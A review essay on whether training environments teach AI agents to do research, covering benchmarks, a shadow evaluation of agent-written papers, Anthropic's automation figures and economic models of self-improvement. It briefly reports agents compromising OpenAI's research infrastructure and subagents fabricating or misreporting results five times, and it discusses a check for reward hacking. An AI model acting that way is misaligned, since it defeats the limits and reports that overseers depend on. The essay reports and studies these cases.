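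The result is too lopsided to be chance, but the way the judge scores papers may explain it. Falck and colleagues point out that nobody has compared the judge's scores on altered papers with human opinion. They suggest that Faraday "innovates better" in a weak sense. The results on papers with changed datasets support a narrower claim, that Faraday can adapt a known experiment. The results on papers with changed claims are harder to interpret, because the judge may have rewarded agreement with a false claim.

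In the last test, Faraday and Claude Opus 4.8 repeated eight experiments from papers at full size, with a limit of eight hours on eight B300 GPUs. That is 64 GPU-hours, about 450 times the one-seventh of a GPU-hour that Faraday had in the later stages of training. Three of the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have remembered them. Faraday scored higher on average and won on five of the eight tasks. But if the two agents were equally good, Faraday would still win five or more tasks 36% of the time, and each agent made only one attempt per task. The test suggests that Faraday still works with much more computing, but not that it keeps its lead over Claude.

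### How far from training are these tests?

| Test | Tasks | Result | What is new | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Dojo competitions | 62 | human rank up 0% to 32% | harness, real data | competition with a given metric |
| MLAgentBench | 5 | score up 0.10 to 0.29 | code and scoring programs | machine-learning experiments with a given metric |
| AutoResearch | 1 | about 5% better | workflow | supplied code and a given metric |
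| NatureBench subset | 10 | 7 matches against 5 | scientific field | four operations, hidden answers, a given metric |
| AI-for-science papers | 68 | first on 60% | scientific field | harness, one-hour limit, type of judge |
| Altered papers | 20 | preferred on 19 | dataset or claim | harness, type of judge, half of the source papers |
| Larger replications | 8 | ahead on 5 | time and computing | harness, type of judge |

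Every test gives the agent a goal. Most also leave the way the agent works unchanged, and no stated time limit is longer than a day. The tests therefore provide almost no evidence about research that lasts for weeks or requires the agent to decide which question is worth asking.

Of the two groups of tests furthest from the training tasks, the ten NatureBench tasks are too few to show a clear lead, although they use a fixed grader, so the agent doesn't have to please a judge. Faraday's held-out set is large enough to show a clear lead, but the score depends on a judge that agrees only modestly with people.

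### Research skill or familiarity with the format?

A trained agent can score higher on a new task because it chooses better experiments, or because it has learned to use the tools, produce a valid submission and keep working until time runs out. Both are useful to a developer, but only choosing better experiments is likely to help in research with a very different format.

The simplest way to separate the two is to change the harness. Zhou and colleagues did this, and the gains were small where the untrained model already submitted reliably, as the 14-billion-parameter model did with AIDE. The strongest evidence of this kind is still the large gain that Du and colleagues' model kept in Claude Code. This rules out familiarity with one harness as the main explanation, but not familiarity with Kaggle competitions.

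The NatureBench and Faraday comparisons don't separate gains in general skill from familiarity with the test harness, because only the trained models had practiced in that harness. Claude and GPT-5.5 ran in their own harnesses, so they differ from Faraday in model, harness and training.

A better test would include a second copy of the base model, trained in the same environments for the same number of steps but rewarded only for valid submissions. If the fully trained model did better than this copy on new tasks, the advantage would have to come from something other than learning the submission format. *ThetaEvolve* included a control like this for mathematical problems. Both models should work in a harness that neither has used, on tasks that take much longer than the training tasks, with a fixed grader or human raters who don't know which model did the work. Some tasks should let the agent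 choose the question.

The test also needs about 90 tasks for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70%, by the usual standard of statistical significance. The full NatureBench has 90 tasks. For replication, Falck and colleagues mention PaperBench as a possible later test because its interface is quite different from Replica's.

### Would more varied training help?

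If transfer grows with the number and variety of environments, developers could expect that generating more tasks would improve models at research less similar to the training tasks. Comparing the models above can't show whether transfer grows this way, because they also differ in their base models, training methods and tests. Those differences could explain why Faraday's gains transferred more widely than SandMLE's, even though Faraday had 242 tasks and SandMLE had 848.

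*ML-AutoResearch* reports one experiment with more training data. Adding attempts by GPT-5.4 to those by GPT-5 raised the 14-billion-parameter model's best-run MLGym score from 1.074 to 1.130. The experiment changed both the amount of data and the teacher, and the comparison uses a single evaluation seed, so it doesn't show what effect a wider range of environments would have.

In the prompt-tuning experiment by Goldie and colleagues, using more tasks clearly helped only within the same areas of machine learning. This would be expected if variety helps mostly on similar tasks, but changing a prompt may teach a model much less than changing its weights. A direct test would train copies of one model on, say, 50, 200 and 800 environments, with the same total number of attempts, and compare them on the same set of tasks that are very different from the training environments. It would also need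 two sets of 200 environments, one from a single area and one from many, to separate the effect of variety from that of number.

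## How do agents perform on the research that frontier laboratories do?

Frontier laboratories rarely disclose which environments they train their models on, so outsiders can't tell how much of a model's research ability comes from practice at machine-learning tasks. Some other developers are more open, such as the Avalon-M1 team, which described its 147 training environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) confirms that the company uses reinforcement learning on its latest models, with a service that provides containers (isolated workspaces where agents can run code). OpenAI temporarily shut this service down in July 2026 after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Neither *Research acceleration* nor Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which gives results for Claude on research tasks, names the training tasks.

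A good result by one of these models could come from pretraining, practice on ordinary programming tasks, its harness, or training in machine-learning environments. A laboratory would have to compare the same model trained with and without these environments to isolate their effect, and neither company's account includes such a comparison.

### Open questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central research question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

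The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to blind peer review, but the results depend heavily on luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

Both questions came from submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One was whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should work without access to the correct labels, going off when a change in the data makes the model less accurate and staying silent when the change is harmless.

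The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of model use, a separate GPU budget and full internet access. It could delegate work to subagents, check how much time and money it had left, and get reviews of its drafts from a subagent and three outside AI tools. The team intervened three times: to fix a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

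The agent did all of the engineering. It surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing, and wrote complete papers. The original authors noted that its first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. They still rejected both papers:

| | Personality traits | Alarm for tabular models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1 to 4) | 1 | 2 |
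| Significance (1 to 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1 to 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1 to 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 |

### Where the attempts went wrong

In both runs, the agent gave up good ideas too early. For the personality question, it planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but it stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method showed some basic positive results, and never tried the other two. For the alarm, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, after small experiments on data it had artificially altered. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline but didn't try a fundamentally different approach. Instead, it wrote a paper claiming that the model's internal workings offer no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap".

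The agent's own reviewer had made much the same criticism, that failing with six hand-designed statistics doesn't prove that nothing would work. But the AI reviews listed such objections alongside many minor ones, and the agent gave them all similar weight. It responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. In both runs it left more than half of its model budget unspent. Both papers also broke the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS could have rejected them without review.

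The AI reviews also matter for training, because Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a program that judged research reliably could drive fast progress through reinforcement learning. The agent's own reviewer agreed with the human verdicts in never recommending acceptance, but both papers were poor, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The agent's reviewer was also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the authors rejected outright. To be useful in training, it would also have to distinguish between papers of slightly different quality.

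Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agent started with more marketable claims and dropped them when its experiments didn't support them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught all five cases.

### How much can two papers show?

To test whether the model or the harness had caused the earlier problems, the team repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Whenever the agent stopped early, a loop sent it a new review of its draft and restarted it. This agent's one improvement was that it found and used a dataset that had changed naturally. Its experiments were again too small, and it made no novel contribution. It also managed its budget badly, this time spending all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

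Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper 30% of the time would still fail twice in a row 49% of the time. Before the experiment, the team surveyed twelve collaborators, whose median forecast was 30%. The stronger evidence is that the agents made much the same mistakes on both questions and with both models, and that these were mistakes of judgment that a bigger budget wouldn't obviously fix.

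The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Nobody tested what a person could do in six days, and the original authors had months and far more GPU time. The agent had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed it toward reporting a negative result. The team couldn't test Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, because Anthropic limits the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected the study's design and interpretation.

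### Tasks with a number to improve

Agents do much better when the goal is a number that a program can measure. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

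This task is easy to check because a timer measures the speed and fixed tests confirm that the code still works. The agent can rewrite the code, time it and try again without anyone judging whether the idea was interesting. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so a 52-fold speedup here doesn't mean that Claude could speed up frontier model training by nearly as much. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all start from the same code.

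Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model well using only a weaker model's supervision. As in RE-Bench, the score is the share of a gap that a method recovers. Here the gap is between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People supplied only the problem and the scoring rule, so the result shows that the agents could design useful experiments. It doesn't show that they were more efficient than the researchers, because they had ten times as many hours if each person worked 40. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a high score on a small, well-defined version of a problem can overstate progress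 on the real one.

Anthropic calls this project open-ended, while Kirgis and colleagues class it as a verifiable task because it has a score to improve. "Open-ended" is similarly ambiguous in Anthropic's figures on everyday use of its coding tool, Claude Code. By May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended sessions, as judged by another copy of Claude, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one example, Claude had to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. It traced the problem to a single setting in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. Nobody had told Claude how to find the cause, but it was obvious when the problem was fixed, whereas a research paper has no such sign that it is finished.

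### Can a model choose the next experiment?

Anthropic tested research judgment more directly, using 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. This improvement would be about two standard errors if the two results were independent samples.

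The test favors the models because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If every research decision were one of these two kinds, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second, it would win more than half overall only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor. The results suggest that such a model would be useful as a second opinion when a project is stuck, but they don't show that it could direct the project.

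### How much of the work does AI lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development is automated. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

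*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic produced these figures. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did the work, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to assess AI-generated work is risky. If Claude overrated automation consistently over time, the error would distort the level more than the trend, so the sharp rise since February is probably real even if 26% is too high.

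The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, AI reduces that time to zero, and the rest takes as long as before. The work would then take 74% as long, making it only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger because AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller because supervision takes time.

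OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

The agents still needed a lot of help, even on tasks of less than a day. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the definition of an intern, which includes human direction. The success figures exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably leaves out much of the open-ended work. High-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the agents' output, and OpenAI says people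 still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

OpenAI also said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 system card, an 81-page technical safety report, doesn't mention this contribution.

### From more code to more research

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) published a simple economic model for estimating how much of the gain reaches research, in which output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does. Let $\beta$ be the share of time that coding took before AI, $g$ the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and $\sigma$ a measure of how easily more code can make up for less of the other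 work. If researchers divide their time in the best way, their output rises by a factor of

$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

The company observes how much more code people write, not $g$ itself. In the simplest case, where $\sigma$ approaches 1, the increase in code equals $g$ and the formula becomes $U = g^{\beta}$. Eight times as much code then means 2.8 times the research output if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and 1.7 times if it took a quarter. Setting $\sigma$ to 0.5 or 2 hardly changes these results. The gain is well below eightfold because people write more code when coding takes less time, and each additional piece of code adds less. The model's author, Thomas Kwa, says that its assumptions and conclusion are his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

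Staff give much higher estimates. In an Anthropic poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the average in informal Slack polls was around 12 times for the company's best internal model. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's speedup doesn't carry over to the whole company.

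In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. Claude had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its size and framing, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

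### An outside estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. It found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall estimate, for well-specified tasks, was about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

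METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, all other causes together would have raised the pace by about 20%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Staff told METR that AI contributed mainly as an assistant to researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

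Anthropic's own estimates are a little lower. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an earlier estimate of at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Both estimates are within METR's interval, so Anthropic and METR don't clearly disagree.

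METR reached its own conclusions, but its assessment isn't fully independent because Anthropic supplied the data. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

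METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. These are the main figures side by side:

| Result | Who judged or measured it | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 times faster | Anthropic, with a timer | one small training program | choosing the problem |
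| 8 times as much code | Anthropic | code merged per engineer | whether the code was needed |
| 12 times as productive | Anthropic staff | their own impression | delays elsewhere in the company |
| 26% of the work | Claude | tasks AI mostly does under supervision | importance and speed |
| 1.9 times the pace | METR, from Anthropic's data | growth in benchmark scores | work that is hard to check |
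| 0 of 2 papers accepted | the original authors | complete research on an open question | work under human direction |

The last two results can both be right. At Anthropic, researchers choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed, and AI speeds up the work in between. Kirgis and colleagues left both of those tasks to the agent, and it failed at them. They say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research of this kind and how much comes from improving well-specified metrics.

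Another shadow evaluation could help answer this by giving some agents an hour of a researcher's direction each day and leaving others to work alone. If only the directed agents produced acceptable papers, a laboratory could supply the missing judgment with relatively little human time. If both groups failed, the doubling in METR's index would be a poor guide to progress on open questions.

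## What can these environments not teach, and does that stop AI research from being learned?

At Anthropic, people still choose the research questions and notice when an approach has failed. Training environments give agents almost no practice at choosing questions. The experiments in these environments are also short and use little compute, so they can miss effects that matter in a frontier model.

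### The question comes with the task

In a competition, a replication task or a research gym, the designer picks the goal before the agent starts, so the agent gets no reward for realizing that the goal isn't worth pursuing. GRPO would cancel out a bonus for the question's importance anyway, because all the attempts in a group work on the same question and would get the same bonus.

Si and colleagues let their model propose any kind of idea, from adjusting a setting to designing a new architecture. But they fixed the starting code, the data and the benchmark, and they picked problems with established baselines so that an idea's effect would be easy to measure. Most designers have to choose problems similarly, so agents mainly practice on questions where researchers already agree on what counts as progress.

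A designer could let the agent choose its own question in each attempt, but would then need a way to compare answers to different questions. If the reward were the percentage improvement on a metric, the agent would learn to look for questions where improvement is easy. How useful the work turns out to be would be a better measure, but that can take years to become clear, and until then a judge could only guess.

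### Small experiments as stand-ins for large ones

Most experiments in these environments take between a few minutes and a day on one GPU. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) calls a small model a proxy when researchers use it to learn about a large one that they can't afford to train repeatedly. A proxy experiment can show convincingly that a change helped the small model, but only larger experiments can show whether it would also help the large one.

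Proxies have a mixed record. In one case that König and colleagues cite, a team accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models that used a thousandth of the compute. Such predictions work best for the pretraining loss, and they often fail when the training data or other parts of the recipe change along with scale. Some abilities appear only above a certain model size, so researchers can't study them in smaller experiments.

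Work on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights, suggests how this could distort a reward. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fastest optimizers trained models with 0.1 billion parameters 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimizer, AdamW, but models with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast. An agent that discovered such an optimizer in an environment with the smaller model would be rewarded for saving 29% of the training, although the saving falls to 9% on the larger model. The agent would also prefer it to a method that is 1.2 times as fast as AdamW at every size, even though that method would be better for the larger model. A short time limit adds another risk, because two optimizers can swap rank during a single training run.

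*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that optimizers that use only the sign of each gradient can beat AdamW when the batches are large enough, but lose this advantage on bigger models. One version of the Muon optimizer gets worse as the model grows, while another, D-Muon, performed consistently in every setting tested.

### When a small change reverses the ranking

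Proxies can also mislead because of how the small experiment is set up. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 ways of preparing pretraining data, first with a 125-million-parameter model and then with a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model. At a standard learning rate, which controls the size of each update, the two rankings disagreed badly. Lowering the small model's learning rate by a factor of 30 raised the correlation between the rankings above 0.95.

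Their explanation starts with the change in validation loss after one update:

$$\Delta \ell \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ the gradient on the training data, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient on the validation data, and $H$ the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how well the training data moves the model in a useful direction. The second term depends on $\eta^2$, so it hardly matters when $\eta$ is tiny.

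Suppose $g_{\text{val}}\cdot g$ is 1.0 and $g^{\top} H g$ is 8 for dataset A, while the values for dataset B are 0.8 and 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0079. With a rate of 0.1, A lowers it by 0.06 and B by 0.07, so the ranking reverses even though neither the data nor the model has changed.

This helps environment designers because a simple change made the small experiments much more informative. But an agent probably wouldn't discover that change from its reward, because a very low learning rate usually produces a poor small model, and an environment that rewards the small model's score would discourage it. The designer would have to build the low rate into the scoring. The evidence also covers only the ranking of datasets, with models of up to 1 billion parameters.

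Better measurement doesn't help if an improvement has no effect at small scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability $C$ depends on algorithmic efficiency $A$ and training compute $T$:

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

Raising $A$ from 10 to 100 leaves $C$ at 100 when $T = 10$, but raises $C$ from 10,000 to 100,000 when $T = 1{,}000$. An agent that only ran experiments at the smaller scale would get no reward for this improvement.

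Real progress may partly follow this pattern. The economists cite an estimate that better pretraining algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at frontier scale. But they point out that researchers may have found methods that favor large models because they wanted to improve large models. People or agents looking for methods that work at small scale might find more of them.

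A small budget can also change what an experiment measures. Researchers who can't afford to repeat pretraining often fine-tune a finished model instead. König and colleagues warn that in privacy research, this exaggerates how much a model reveals about its training data. Fine-tuning often repeats each example several times, whereas pretraining usually shows it once, early enough for the model to forget it. An agent trained on such experiments could learn to sacrifice performance to prevent leaks that would rarely happen.

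### What would longer experiments cost?

Cai and colleagues trained their model for 400 updates with 64 attempts each, for a total of 25,600 attempts. They used 80 GPUs for two days to run the programs, so an attempt took about nine GPU-minutes on average. The next table shows what the same number of attempts would require with longer experiments, at the $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour that Rank and colleagues assume for an H100:

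| Compute for each attempt | Total compute | Cost | Time for 400 updates in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU for a day | 70 GPU-years | $1.5 to $1.8 million | 400 days |
| Eight GPUs for a week | about 3,900 GPU-years | $86 to $103 million | 7.7 years |

Most academic groups can't afford the larger bill, but the biggest AI companies probably can. Time is a harder problem. If each update has to wait for week-long attempts by the latest version of the model, 400 updates take 400 weeks, no matter how many GPUs a company buys. Asynchronous training can avoid the wait, but the model then learns from attempts by much older versions of itself. The company could instead make 40 updates with 640 attempts each and finish in 40 weeks, but the model might learn less from fewer updates.

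This training would also compete with ordinary research for compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

### Late payoffs and rare successes

The length of an attempt also determines which decisions can earn credit. Suppose an agent has time for $H$ experiments worth one point each. It could instead spend the time of three experiments on a better evaluation tool, which would double the value of the rest. The tool pays off only if

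$$2(H - 3) > H$$

so the agent needs time for more than six experiments. If it has time for five, building the tool earns four points instead of five, and training will discourage it. In a project with 50 experiments, the tool would have earned 94 points instead of 50. A tool or dataset can also be most useful in somebody else's project, and a reward at the end of the attempt can't reflect that.

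Training can't reinforce a success that never happens. Cai and colleagues save compute by giving low priority to starting points where all attempts fail, but this steers practice away from the hardest problems. If an agent had a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a discovery in each attempt, a training run of 25,600 attempts would have a 23% chance of including it at least once.

Designers can help by giving partial credit or starting with easier versions of a task. This works if they know which intermediate steps are useful. In open research, people often find that out only after someone has solved the problem.

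### The case that AI research is learnable

AI research is still easier to practice than most other sciences because its experiments run on computers. A developer can run many copies in parallel, and programs can measure losses, speeds and benchmark scores. *Frontis-MA1* therefore presents machine-learning engineering as a practical testbed for recursive self-improvement. It also acknowledges that recursive self-improvement would require a stronger loop, in which each new system keeps improving the process that produces its successors. FrontisAI has a commercial interest in this view because it develops and promotes such systems.

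Si and colleagues at Stanford also support this view, writing that automated researchers could turn compute into discoveries at scale if the approach succeeds. Their training converged on simple ideas, but they treat this as a weakness of the learning algorithm that future work might fix.

Small, safe improvements can also add up. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, according to a METR study reported by The Decoder. That is an average speedup of only 4.4% per improvement, compounded. METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that each 1% of speedup took people about 16 hours of work, and two of the main contributors said most of the time went into ideas that failed. Much of this looks like work that agents could do in parallel.

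But agents have contributed little to the speedrun so far. METR gave six models a version from March 2026 that people had heavily optimized, and they made only small improvements. They might have done better starting from an earlier version with more easy improvements left, but frontier laboratories also start from code that experts have already improved.

Skill at short tasks may also carry over to longer ones. Cai and colleagues trained their model on single revisions, then tested it in attempts of up to 12 hours. The untrained model mostly stopped improving within six hours, while the trained one kept improving until the end. But 12 hours is much shorter than most research projects. Greater reliability at each step can also matter a lot in a long project. If all 100 steps of a project must succeed, raising each step's success rate from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of finishing from 37%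 to 90%. This calculation assumes that the agent already knows which steps to take.

When work has no clean metric, a judge can provide some of the reward. Falck and colleagues chose replication because it gives the judge more to check than a new paper would, and because people can more easily confirm the judge's verdicts. They argue that fitting a large experiment into an hour also makes the agent practice decisions typical of open-ended research.

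Researchers at frontier labs point to how quickly AI has taken over parts of their work. In Anthropic's account, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, people wrote the code themselves until 2023, then used chatbots for short pieces, and from 2025 had agents that could write whole files. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously. Anthropic sells AI models and benefits if investors and customers expect rapid progress. But it also warns that full recursive self-improvement could make it harder for humans to keep control of AI.

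### The case against

Falck and colleagues also criticize training on metrics. They argue that a reward for the broad goal of scientific research is hard, if not impossible, to define, and that methods found by improving a benchmark tend not to generalize. They add that the people who made the discoveries behind great inventions almost never had those inventions in mind. An agent that pursued only the final metric would have had little reason to make such discoveries.

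The historical argument is stronger than the claim about generalization, because some solutions from metric-based search do work elsewhere. For example, the GPU program from TTT-Discover was also fast on other types of GPU. Falck and colleagues work at Inherent, a company that trains research agents with judges, so they have a commercial interest too. Their method requires the designer to choose a paper and a figure, so it doesn't teach an agent to choose a problem either.

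Judging ideas without testing them is a poor substitute for experiments. According to Si and colleagues, earlier studies found that language models' ideas often looked convincing but proved ineffective when human researchers tried them. A reward based on such judgments would avoid the slow, expensive experiments needed to test ideas properly, but it would teach a model to write convincing ideas whether or not they work.

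One possible answer is to base rewards on records of past research. Anthropic compared models' suggestions for the next step with how real research sessions had turned out, and a developer could use such comparisons in training. But these records cover only the path the researcher took. If the model suggests a different path, a judge has to guess where it would have led, unless someone runs the experiment.

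Current models may not have learned a skill even when there is a clear test of success. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of recent system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI, models usually beat people on optimization problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. A developer can often test whether a bug is gone, so the lack of a test can't be the only obstacle.

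Progress may also depend on data that agents can't easily produce. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering and better post-training data. They consider filtering a one-time gain but think post-training data may be easier to keep expanding, partly because AI systems could help design new reinforcement-learning environments.

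### Would automating only the checkable part be enough?

AI could speed up research a great deal without learning to choose problems, by making experiments faster and cheaper so that people could test more of their own ideas. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this kind of speedup from self-reinforcing progress. It defines a number, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$, that compares how strongly better AI feeds back into AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. When $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one generation of models to the next. In the paper's simplest model, a higher baseline level of research productivity speeds up progress but doesn't change $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$.

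The usual reply is that the part AI can't improve will eventually set the pace. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could happen when training a model requires two processes with separate compute costs. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are their efficiencies, the overall efficiency $A$ is given by

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose each process costs one unit of compute at first, and AI can improve only the second:

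| Efficiency of the second process | Total cost | Overall improvement |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 2.00 | none |
| 10 times better | 1.10 | 1.8 times |
| 100 times better | 1.01 | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times better | 1.001 | 1.998 times |

The first tenfold improvement helps a lot, and everything after it adds very little. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Some processes also have a natural limit. If a GPU program already uses half of the hardware's capacity, for example, an agent can't make it more than twice as fast.

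They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. The environments in use today also favor work that is easy to check, so training in them would probably strengthen the parts of research already moving fastest.

The limit in the table assumes that the first process never improves. But people no longer needed for the second process could work on the first, and agents might eventually learn to improve it too. Cunningham and colleagues also give an example of how narrow progress could spread. A system that only tries to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release, which would help with many other kinds of work. Still, they think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term in easily checked fields, such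 as software and mathematics, than across the economy.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists including two at METR and one affiliated with Epoch AI, try to estimate whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. By this they mean that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. Their condition is

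$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\cdot \varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, $g_A$, divided by the growth rate of research effort, $g_R$. Research effort combines human work, AI work and compute for experiments. The other two factors are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how much research effort increases as AI improves, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much AI improves as algorithms improve.

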